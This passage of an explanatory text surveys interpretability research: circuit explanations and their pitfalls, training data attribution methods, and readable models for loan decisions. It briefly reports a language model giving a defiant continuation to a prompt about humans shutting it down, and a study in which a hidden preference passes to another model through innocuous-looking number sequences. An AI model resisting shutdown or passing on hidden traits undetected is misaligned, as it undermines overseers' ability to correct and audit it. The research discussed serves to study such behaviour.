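The result strongly suggests that the replacement signals contribute to the mistakes. But the search could try up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so it would help to know how often similar changes turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. A restored signal might also give the circuit information it couldn't have computed itself.

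Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the yardstick is limited too. It measures behaviour, which doesn't identify a mechanism, so either-but-not-both and one-alone would score equally well on it. It also uses replacement signals, so it doesn't directly measure the untouched model. The study shows that a standard score can be a poor guide even to behaviour, but it doesn't show that the circuit with the better behaviour is the real one.

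### Mappings that fit anything

In the XOR network, each step of an algorithm corresponded to one unit. Researchers usually allow more flexible mappings, since a concept may involve many neurons. Distributed alignment search, a common method, learns a mapping from the network's activations to new variables. Researchers swap one of these variables and translate the result back into activations. Training adjusts the mapping so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

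If the mapping can be any reversible function, success means very little. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such a mapping can align any network with any algorithm under five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every input must produce a distinct state in every layer, and every layer must have states that lead to each possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

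The mapping can act as a huge lookup table. Because every input leaves a distinct state, the table can identify the input and supply whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can select a state that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the table performs.

In practice, researchers have to learn the mapping from examples, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they will find it. Sutter and colleagues tried this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Flexible mappings achieved 100% interchange accuracy even with untrained models, which can't do the task.

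Two further results are more encouraging. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names not in the mapping's training sentences. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only once the language model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to take this as evidence for linear mappings, but admit that they can't justify it formally.

Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are" and also has a neuron for the subject's gender, which nothing else in the model uses. Suppose a state has two values, the first for gender and the second for grammatical number. The state is (−2, −1) for a man and (2, −1) for a woman. The model writes "is" when the second value is negative and "are" when it is positive, so both subjects get "is".

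Now suppose a mapping treats the diagonal direction (1, 1) as one variable. If we give the man the woman's value along this diagonal, his state moves by (2, 2) to (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but this result makes it look as if it does. The mapping has combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that changes the output. Here the gender value of 0 could make us suspicious, because no real subject has it, but such a clue is harder to spot among thousands of numbers. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found features of this kind in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

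### Why a complete search is impractical

The most direct way to show that an explanation is unique is to test every candidate and find that only one works, but the number of candidates doubles with each part that a circuit may include or leave out. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and 50 have about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing all the subsets of 50 neurons at a thousand per second would take more than 35,000 years, and a language model has far more than 50 neurons.

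For particular cases, there might be a faster method than trying every subset. But Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational complexity of such questions, and take it to mean that the difficulty is intrinsic and may limit what the field can achieve.

Automatic searches take shortcuts. Makou and colleagues used one that tests connections one after another and removes those whose removal has little effect. Suppose two connections carry the same signal and the model needs only one of them. The search can remove whichever it tests first, but must then keep the other. A small change in the examples can change which one it keeps, and the finished circuit doesn't show that there was an alternative. A search that returns only one circuit is therefore no evidence that only one exists.

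### Equally accurate models that work differently

Two networks may be equally accurate but produce their answers for quite different reasons. Sun and Toneva (2026) built clear examples for *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, using the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 were more than 96% accurate.

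Sun and Toneva also devised a test for whether two networks work the same way, even if nobody knows how either works. They create variants of one network with the same mechanism by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether the second network's activations resemble those of the variants as closely as the first network's do. A score near 1 means the two networks are indistinguishable by this comparison. Sorting networks scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with counting networks.

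In completing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 when compared with each other. Comparisons within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

If one bank's network relies on debts and another, equally accurate network relies on postcodes, an applicant refused by both will receive contradictory explanations, though each may be true of its own network. A bank should therefore explain a decision using the network that made it, not an equally accurate retrained copy.

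Contradictory explanations of the same network are a more serious problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions a case in which two research groups studied the same model on an algorithmic task. Each published an explanation that appeared valid, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent, so at least one of the explanations must be wrong or incomplete.

### How to respond to rival explanations

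One response is to restrict the mappings. Philosophers had already faced a similar problem when they tried to say what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping from the system's states to the computation's, and critics argued that almost anything would then count as a computer. Geiger and colleagues discuss which mappings to allow, and argue that researchers should settle such questions by how well explanations generalise and predict.

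Restrictions help, but they need a justification. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. If it doesn't, a linear mapping may miss a real mechanism, and the gender example shows that it can also find a false one. Designers can avoid part of the problem by fixing the explanatory variables before training, but this doesn't help with existing networks.

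Another response is to require several tests that can fail for different reasons. Yavuz found that setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model needed a signal from these neurons, but the signal was nearly the same for every question, which the comparison with random neurons could not have revealed. There was therefore no evidence that the signal contained information about a particular city.

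*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes two more tests. A circuit should stay much the same across inputs within a task, and it should differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole components mostly contained the same blocks whatever the task, so they passed the first test but failed the second. Circuits made of neurons differed between unrelated tasks, but they also varied too much across inputs within a task to pass the first test.

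Simplicity can also help to choose between explanations, but only to a limited extent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it among the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, along with success on data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed. Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

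The most permissive response is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Accepting any such explanation is reasonable as long as the explanations agree about everything the user intends to do, but they can disagree about how to change the network. Suppose the bank decides that clerks should also review applicants who have both a salary and savings. An engineer who has found "a AND b" in v₂ can make the change by setting v₂ to zero, which turns XOR into OR. An engineer who has found it in u₃ and sets u₃ to zero will change nothing.

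### A procedure for checking an explanation

1. Write down the claim and at least one rival. The claim should name the variables, their locations and the inputs it covers. For the bank, the rivals might be that the network uses the area itself or only the low incomes that are common there.

2. Choose the type of mapping before seeing the results, and give a reason for it. Then try the same type on an untrained copy of the network and on a rule that the network clearly doesn't follow, such as the one linking gender to verbs. If these do as well as the real explanation, its score is worthless as evidence.

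3. Run interchange interventions on inputs that played no part in finding the explanation, preferably with new names and wording. Report separately the pairs in which the answer should change, because a unit that does nothing can score well on the others.

4. Repeat the circuit search with different examples and random starting points. Test each circuit on the inputs that produced the others. If they all work equally well, concentrate on the parts they share. If the circuit is small enough, test all its subsets.

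5. Replace the missing signals in more than one way, including with signals from similar inputs. When testing a circuit, keep only the connections it contains. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of its components could raise its accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

6. Look for an intervention about which the remaining explanations disagree, and carry it out. In the XOR network, anyone who thinks that the output depends on "a AND b" in u₃ will expect a change there to matter, and it doesn't. If no practical experiment separates the explanations, report all of them and rely only on the predictions they share.

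## Tracing behaviour back to training

Suppose an audit confirms that the bank's network refuses people partly because of their postcodes. The applicant may then ask which past borrowers' records led it to do that. Researchers try to answer such questions with training data attribution, which estimates how an output would change if certain training examples were missing or different.

### What would have happened without an example

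Let f be the network's score for the applicant. The effect of removing a training example z is

Δ(z) = f(trained without z) − f(trained with z)

The bank could measure this by retraining the network without z, but doing so for each of a million borrowers would take a million training runs.

Comparing training runs also requires choosing what to hold fixed. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, two runs on the same data produce slightly different networks. Suppose chance alone moves the applicant's score by about 0.05 from run to run, while removing one borrower moves it by 0.001. A single new run with new random choices could not show the effect of removing that borrower.

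Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate two questions behind this difficulty. Averaging over many random runs without the borrower shows what the bank's training procedure would tend to produce. Repeating the original run without the borrower, but with the same starting weights and data order, shows what this particular network would have done. An applicant asking about their own refusal is asking about this particular network. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, researchers often confuse the two questions, although the answers can differ. Late training examples have more influence, so a borrower near the end of the actual run might matter much more in that run than on average over reshuffled runs.

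Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing part of the data mixture are different counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify a conclusion about another.

### The influence function

Statisticians have a shortcut that avoids retraining. They calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in an example's weight, then extrapolate to removing it completely. Suppose training has minimised the average loss over n examples, giving the weights θ. If we add a small extra weight ε to example z, the output changes at the rate

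I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the example's loss, which determines the direction in which training on the example moves the weights. H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how quickly that loss rises as the weights move in each direction. The gradient ∇f(θ) converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the output. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in the output is −I(z)/n.

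Finding the mean of 1, 2 and 6 is a very small case of training, because the mean, θ = 3, minimises the average of ½(θ − z)². For the number 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. The Hessian H is 1, and ∇f is also 1 because the output is θ itself. The influence I is therefore 3, so the predicted change in the mean from removing 6 is −3/3 = −1. The actual change is −1.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

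The prediction falls short because the formula uses a slope of 1 throughout, while the actual slope increases as the weight on 6 falls. If that weight is w and the other numbers have weight 1, the mean is (3 + 6w)/(2 + w), and its slope rises from 1 at w = 1 to 2.25 at w = 0.

| Numbers removed | Real change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.67 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| 6 | −1.50 | −1.00 |
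| 2 and 6 | −2.00 | −0.67 |

For each single number removed, the formula predicts two thirds of the real change, so it still ranks the numbers correctly. With a million numbers, the error would be only one part in a million. The formula is less accurate when a group is removed. For 2 and 6 together, it adds the separate predictions and gets only a third of the real change. Adding the exact individual effects would also give too small a change, since +0.5 and −1.5 add up to −1 and the real change is −2.

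### Why deep networks are harder

The loss for the mean is bowl-shaped, and the calculation goes straight to the bottom. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) explain in *STRIDE* that influence functions assume a network's loss is also bowl-shaped around the final weights and that training has reached the bottom. Deep networks violate both assumptions. In a direction where the loss is flat, H is zero and has no inverse, so the formula fails unless researchers adjust it.

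Another obstacle is that H has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights, far too many to store, let alone invert. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and represents its part of H with much smaller matrices.

The formula also ignores the path that training took. If the loss is bowl-shaped, training ends at the same point whatever the order of the examples. But a deep network's training can end at many different points, and removing an early example can change which one it reaches.

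### What each method needs

Attribution methods differ in how much of the training they need to know about.

| Records needed | Typical method | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights and training data | Influence functions | The effect of slightly reweighting an example |
| Several checkpoints and the data | TracIn | An example's direct contribution at the saved points |
| Everything needed to repeat the run | MAGIC | What this particular network would have done |
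| Many networks trained on different subsets | Datamodels | What a new network would do on average |

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also work from the final weights and the data, but they estimate how training on the model's own output would affect its loss on the training examples, instead of the reverse. They make one copy of the model slightly more likely to produce the output and another slightly less likely, then look for the training examples whose loss differs most between the copies. For four outputs from a small model trained on literature, they removed up to 100 of the highest-ranking passages and retrained the model. The loss on the outputs rose more than when they removed the passages that three other methods had chosen. Retraining without the passages tests the counterfactual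 directly, though four outputs are a very small sample.

### Splitting a prediction among the updates

With records from during training, we can follow a prediction as it develops. Every update changes the output for an input x, and the changes add up to the difference between the trained and untrained network:

f_T(x) − f₀(x) = [f₁(x) − f₀(x)] + [f₂(x) − f₁(x)] + …

If the steps are small and the loss is half the squared error, one update changes the output by about

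η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ)) K_t(x, xᵢ)

where K_t(x, xᵢ) = ∇f_t(x) · ∇f_t(xᵢ). The error yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ) measures how much the network still had to learn from example i at that moment. K_t is large and positive when the weight changes that raise the output for xᵢ also raise it for x. The bank's log of its two-weight model was a special case, in which K_t was simply the overlap between two applications. TracIn approximates a sum of this kind from a few checkpoints.

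Pedro Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) extends the sum to the whole of training. If the steps are infinitely small, we can add up K_t along the route the weights took to get the path kernel:

K_path(x, xᵢ) = ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

The trained network's output is then

f(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ)

where b is the output before training. This has the same form as the score of a support vector machine. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) notes why people find such models interpretable: the training examples closest to the input are responsible for the answer. Domingos's theorem seems to extend this advantage to every network trained by gradient descent.

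The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because a support vector machine gives each stored case one fixed coefficient, while the theorem's aᵢ depends on x. It is an average of the example's error signal over training, weighted by K_t(x, xᵢ). Suppose the network had a large error on one borrower early in training and a small one later. That borrower gets a large coefficient for an applicant whose gradients resembled the borrower's early on, and a small one for an applicant whose gradients resembled them only later. Calculating the path kernel also requires the weights from the whole of training, so the theorem doesn't help someone who has only the finished network.

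The split also does not show how the prediction would change if an example were removed. Take a model with one weight, ŷ = wx, that starts at zero and learns with a step size of 0.5 from two borrowers, one after the other. Both have x = 1, and both repaid (y = 1). The first update raises w to 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5, so the second raises w to 0.75. The split therefore credits the earlier borrower with 0.5 and the later one with 0.25. But without the earlier borrower, the later one's update would have started from an error of 1 and raised w to 0.5. Removing either borrower therefore lowers the prediction by 0.25, from 0.75 to 0.5.

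### Replaying the training run

To get the counterfactual right, a method has to account for how later updates respond to a missing example. If example z had been missing from update s, the output would have changed by roughly

Δf ≈ η_s ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] ∇L(z, θ_s)

Each factor in square brackets describes how one later update shrinks, enlarges or redirects the disturbance. For the earlier of the two borrowers, the gradient is −1 and there is one later update, with a factor of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The result is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25, as it should be. For the later borrower, there are no bracketed factors, and 0.5 × (−0.5) again gives −0.25.

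This formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most large models with AdamW, whose updates also depend on earlier gradients and are scaled separately for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and tests both versions by retraining with an example left out of a single update. For a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text at a medium learning rate, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.43 to 0.83.

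MAGIC calculates the derivative of an output with respect to the weight of every training example, for whatever update rule the developers used. It starts with the effect of the model's final weights on the output and works back through training. At each update, it records how much each example contributed, then converts the effect of the current model weights into the effect of the previous ones. An example's total is the sum of its contributions to all the updates that used it.

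Storing the network after every update would take too much space, so the program saves only some checkpoints. *GUILD* (2026), which uses the technique to choose data for imitation learning, explains that the program recreates any missing state by rerunning the updates since the previous checkpoint. This works only if the developers also kept the data order, random choices and settings.

### How well the estimates match retraining

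Researchers usually test attribution methods as follows:

1. Remove a random part of the training data, often 1%.

2. Train again and record how the outputs change.

3. Predict the same changes by adding up the scores of the removed examples.

4. Repeat this for many random subsets and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and real changes.

This linear datamodeling score is 1 if the method ranks the subsets perfectly and about 0 if its ranking is random. The score doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. The predictions for removing 1, 2 or 6 from the mean would score 1, although each is a third too small.

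Recent results range from nearly perfect to nearly useless. Deng and colleagues report correlations for single examples, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Study | Training traced | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Fine-tuning of Gemma-2B | 0.97 |
| Deng and colleagues | Fine-tuning of Llama 3.2-1B | 0.28–0.67 |
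| Dagli and colleagues | Pretraining of models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters | 0.16–0.18 |

The length and speed of training are part of the explanation. Deng and colleagues found that the error grows with the learning rate and with the number of updates after the example. For Llama, their correlation was best at the lowest learning rate and worst at the highest. Ilyas and Engstrom also require training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights has a predictable effect, but many ordinary training procedures aren't. One workaround is to begin the attribution after a few hundred training steps, but this ignores everything the network learned before then.

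In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to a whole pretraining run. They trained an 86-million-parameter language model on web text and arithmetic, then tried to trace its ability to solve problems that require adding before multiplying. The training data contained multiplication followed by addition but never the opposite order. As the calculation worked back through 30,518 updates, its numbers grew by about 0.4–0.5% per step. Over that many steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the numbers prevented the overflow, but the scores then had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.17 with retraining in two runs, no better than chance.

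The method worked well over short stretches. Lee and colleagues traced four windows of 100 updates in a larger model, from before it could solve the problems until it solved most of them. Correlations were at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. Comparing gradients at one checkpoint gave correlations near zero on the same test.

When training was repeated with another random seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation with the original ones. Broad types of data were more consistent, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the researchers removed all the worked examples from part of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. The test used the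 same format as the worked examples, so the model may have needed them partly to learn the format.

### What it costs

One MAGIC calculation takes about three to five times as long as training the network. This is practical for a small model and one disputed decision, but 500 decisions would take at least 1,500 times as long as training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by tracing weighted combinations of predictions and using the results to estimate each prediction's scores. With 50 calculations for 500 predictions, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.34 for an image classifier and 0.39 for a fine-tuned language model. A separate calculation for every prediction gave correlations of 0.91 and 0.995.

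Dagli and colleagues' method, STRIDE, avoids replaying training by learning small adjustments to a model's activations that imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data. It then works out which training examples best explain the adjustments' effects on an output, assuming that only a few matter. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on their largest model, and they estimate that the most accurate alternative would have taken 116 hours. STRIDE did best in the pretraining comparison, but its correlation was below 0.2.

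One of their examples shows the danger of reading too much into such scores. Given the words "When humans try to shut me down, I will", the language model OLMo-2-7B produced a defiant continuation. The method traced this to a legal text advising government contractors to keep working during a US government shutdown. The text may have influenced the continuation, but nobody retrained the model without it to check. Given the low correlation, the match could easily be a coincidence of vocabulary.

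### Finding the documents that matter

Suppose a model learned a fact from 50 documents. Removing any one of them would hardly matter, because the model would still learn the fact from the other 49. But someone who asks where the model learned the fact would want to see all 50. Interchangeable code words in an input pose the same difficulty.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution methods can find all the sources of a fact. They taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. With one document per fact, an influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources, and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions, TRAK found almost none. An ordinary word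 search did well throughout, because each fact had distinctive words.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the methods handle tokens the model already predicts confidently. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so when the model has learned a fact well enough to give the crucial token 99% probability, that token's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without the factor. Irrelevant words then outweigh it when the gradients are averaged over the whole document. Removing the factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of sources that one simple method found from 1% to 100% in a difficult case. The scores still don't predict how the model would behave if it had been trained without a given document.

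Different kinds of attribution methods also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately about which examples mattered, but methods based on different kinds agreed little. An auditor who used only one method could therefore give the applicant a different list of borrowers from the one another method would produce.

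### Changing the data on purpose

If a method has found training examples that encourage a behaviour, removing them should weaken that behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four language models that were learning to follow instructions. The behaviour they studied was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to find the 2.5% of examples that should have encouraged it most and the 2.5% that should have discouraged it most. But removing these examples or doubling their weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and didn't reliably work better than doing the same to random examples.

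The researchers then kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers to teach the model either to decline or not to. This had a much larger and more consistent effect than rewriting random examples. The influence scores were evidently useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they poorly predicted the effect of removing them. But rewriting adds new information, so its success isn't evidence that the original answers caused the behaviour.

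Whole documents may also be the wrong unit for tracing behaviour. Matlin and colleagues discuss an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common words and stray tokens in harmless text. After correcting for this and penalising only about 2% of tokens during training, Coalson and colleagues reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

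### Tracing a part of the network

Unlike the methods so far, which trace an output back to training, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces a component inside the network. It studies induction heads, parts of a language model's attention that continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Ana Lima" and "Ana" appears again, an induction head makes "Lima" more likely.

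Their method changes the influence function in two ways. It replaces the output with a measure f_probe of how well the component does its job, and it uses only the component's own weights θ_sub:

I(z) = −∇f_probe(θ_sub)ᵀ H_sub⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_sub)

The researchers scored the training text that four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, had seen while their induction heads were forming. When they repeated this part of training without the highest-scoring samples, leaving out up to 10% of the text, the heads formed later or more weakly. When they duplicated those samples, the heads formed sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples made almost no difference. The highest-scoring samples were very repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense, because copying earlier text helps a model predict repetitive text.

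The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the influential text was missing or duplicated. They developed to some extent even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. The influential samples therefore help explain when an induction head appears, but no short list of documents could explain why the model has one at all, because the more general cause is the repetition throughout ordinary text.

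The interventions also improved or worsened the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt, in line with their effect on the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan regard this as direct causal evidence that the heads support that ability. It is good evidence of a connection, but repetitive text also trains the rest of the network, so the text might have improved the heads and the ability separately. The researchers also applied their method to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but only examined the highest-scoring text because retraining would have cost too much.

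### The case for studying training

Biderman and colleagues argue that research focuses too much on finished models. When a model misbehaves, developers usually correct it with further training or filters, without asking how the fault arose. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for words such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' requests. This made the pictures more varied but didn't remove the model's underlying bias.

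Some researchers say that most interpretability research explains why a model gave a certain output for a certain input. They would rather ask why the model developed the behaviour, since an answer could apply to every model that the same process produces. They suggest judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, adjust the training as it runs, and eventually design training that produces the properties they want. Researchers can already predict a model's final loss fairly well from its size and computing budget. They have also had some success predicting what a model will memorise, and checkpoints from partway through its training are a better guide to this than smaller, fully trained models.

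Lee and colleagues' results support this approach in one respect. A general theory needs patterns that recur, and they found that patterns for types of data held across several training runs, although scores for individual blocks of text applied only to one. But such a theory can't replace the study of finished models, because one network's refusal may rest on a quirk that most training runs would not produce. Most people who need explanations also have no access to the training run.

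### What a finished model reveals

Without a log, an investigator has to look for traces in the model itself. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for traces of the order in which a model learned things. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another, replacing the real names with random ones so that the names were new to the model. They then asked it questions about the people and averaged its activations for each set. Along one direction in activation space, the six averages lay in exactly the order of training.

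Probes could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy. With some extra training, the model could name the right set about 80% of the time for people not included in that extra training. When the original training mixed all six sets from the start, the probes did no better than chance, so differences between the sets alone don't explain the probes' earlier accuracy.

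The direction mostly tracked how recently the model had been trained on something. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, that set moved to the most recent position. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because the probes still distinguished the first set from the last about 63% of the time after 30 more rounds of training on all the sets mixed together, which made every set equally recent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent creates no pressure to erase a difference that doesn't interfere with the task.

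This trace gives only the rough order in which the model learned groups of facts. It doesn't identify the training examples or show what the model inferred from them. The researchers also had to train the probes on people whose place in that order they already knew.

Narrow fine-tuning, meaning further training on one specialised subject, can leave a more readable trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models from before and after such training on unrelated text and subtracted one set of activations from the other at the first few tokens. Adding this difference to the model's activations as it wrote made its text resemble the fine-tuning data in subject and format. An AI agent with access to these results identified the subject of the fine-tuning much better than agents that could only question the model.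 Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace, so this approach probably works less well on models with more varied training.

Even an investigator who has all the training data may not be able to tell from it what the model learned. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

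The effect usually disappeared when the two models had different origins, so the numbers can't have contained an ordinary hidden message that any model could learn. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain the effect. Suppose two networks start from the same weights and the first is then changed slightly. If the second takes a small enough training step to imitate the first's outputs, its weights can't move away from the first's, whatever the outputs are about. In networks that started from different weights, the same weight can have an entirely different role, so imitation need not transfer the trait.

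An attribution method might correctly identify number sequences in the training data as the cause of a model's preference for owls, and retraining without them could confirm it. But reading the numbers would not reveal why they had that effect. To explain it, an investigator would also need to know which model generated the numbers and which animal that model had been told to love.

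## Training networks whose reasons can be read

Probes, circuits and influence scores are used to explain trained networks that were not designed to be explainable. Designers can instead decide before training what form an explanation should take, and train only models that can be explained in that form.

### Rules that need no explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read. Rudin mainly criticizes the common practice of fitting a simple model to an opaque one and presenting the simple model as an explanation. If the simple model matched the opaque one perfectly, nobody would need the opaque one. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about one decision in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

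A model built to imitate another can also match its outputs while using different inputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the linear model could rely on race even if COMPAS used only the other two.

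Rudin's alternative is a model short enough to print. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who:

- is 18 to 20 years old and male,
- is 21 to 23 years old with two or three earlier offences, or
- has more than three earlier offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Clerical errors are also less of a problem with a short list. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of completed questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. Being readable doesn't make the rule any more justified, but it lets a defendant see that the list uses sex and argue that a court shouldn't.

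CORELS chooses the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list is computationally hard because there are so many possible lists, but CORELS solved this case in under a minute.

Rudin suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which whoever deploys an opaque model must prove that no such alternative exists, and predicts that few opaque models would meet this requirement.

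### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models generally perform worse, which is the usual objection to them. The evidence for her view is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as loan applications. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. An interpretable model predicted defaults just as well and won a prize. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

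Rudin also argues from theory that a limited amount of data usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, known as the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This variety is also why equally accurate networks can give contradictory explanations, but here it gives designers a choice. The argument is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that one exists for every task, and nobody has found, for example, a short list of rules that can continue an arbitrary English text.

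Readable models also take expertise and time to build, and a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could use a free list of three rules instead.

Readable models are harder to build for images and text because a rule about one pixel or one word rarely means much. Designers therefore usually let a deep network process the input and require only the last part of the model to be readable.

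### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced one such design, the concept bottleneck, in 2020. A network first scores the input on each of a list of named concepts, and a simple function then computes the output from those scores. Every training example needs labels for the concepts as well as the answer, and training penalises errors in both.

Suppose the bank's network scores an application on three concepts, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It also adds a remainder for anything the concepts don't cover. The bank approves applicants whose total is above zero.

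| Part | Concept score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| Savings | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Heavy debts | 0.8 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Unexplained remainder | | | −0.9 |
| Total | | | −0.2 |

The applicant is just below the threshold, so the bank refuses the loan. The contributions add up exactly to the total, and they also predict the effect of changing a concept. Setting "heavy debts" to zero and leaving the other concepts unchanged will raise the total by 1.6, to 1.4. The prediction passes the agreement test with no error.

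But the three named concepts add up to +0.7, which would have meant approval. The bank therefore can't explain this refusal by the debts alone, because something outside the named concepts changed the result.

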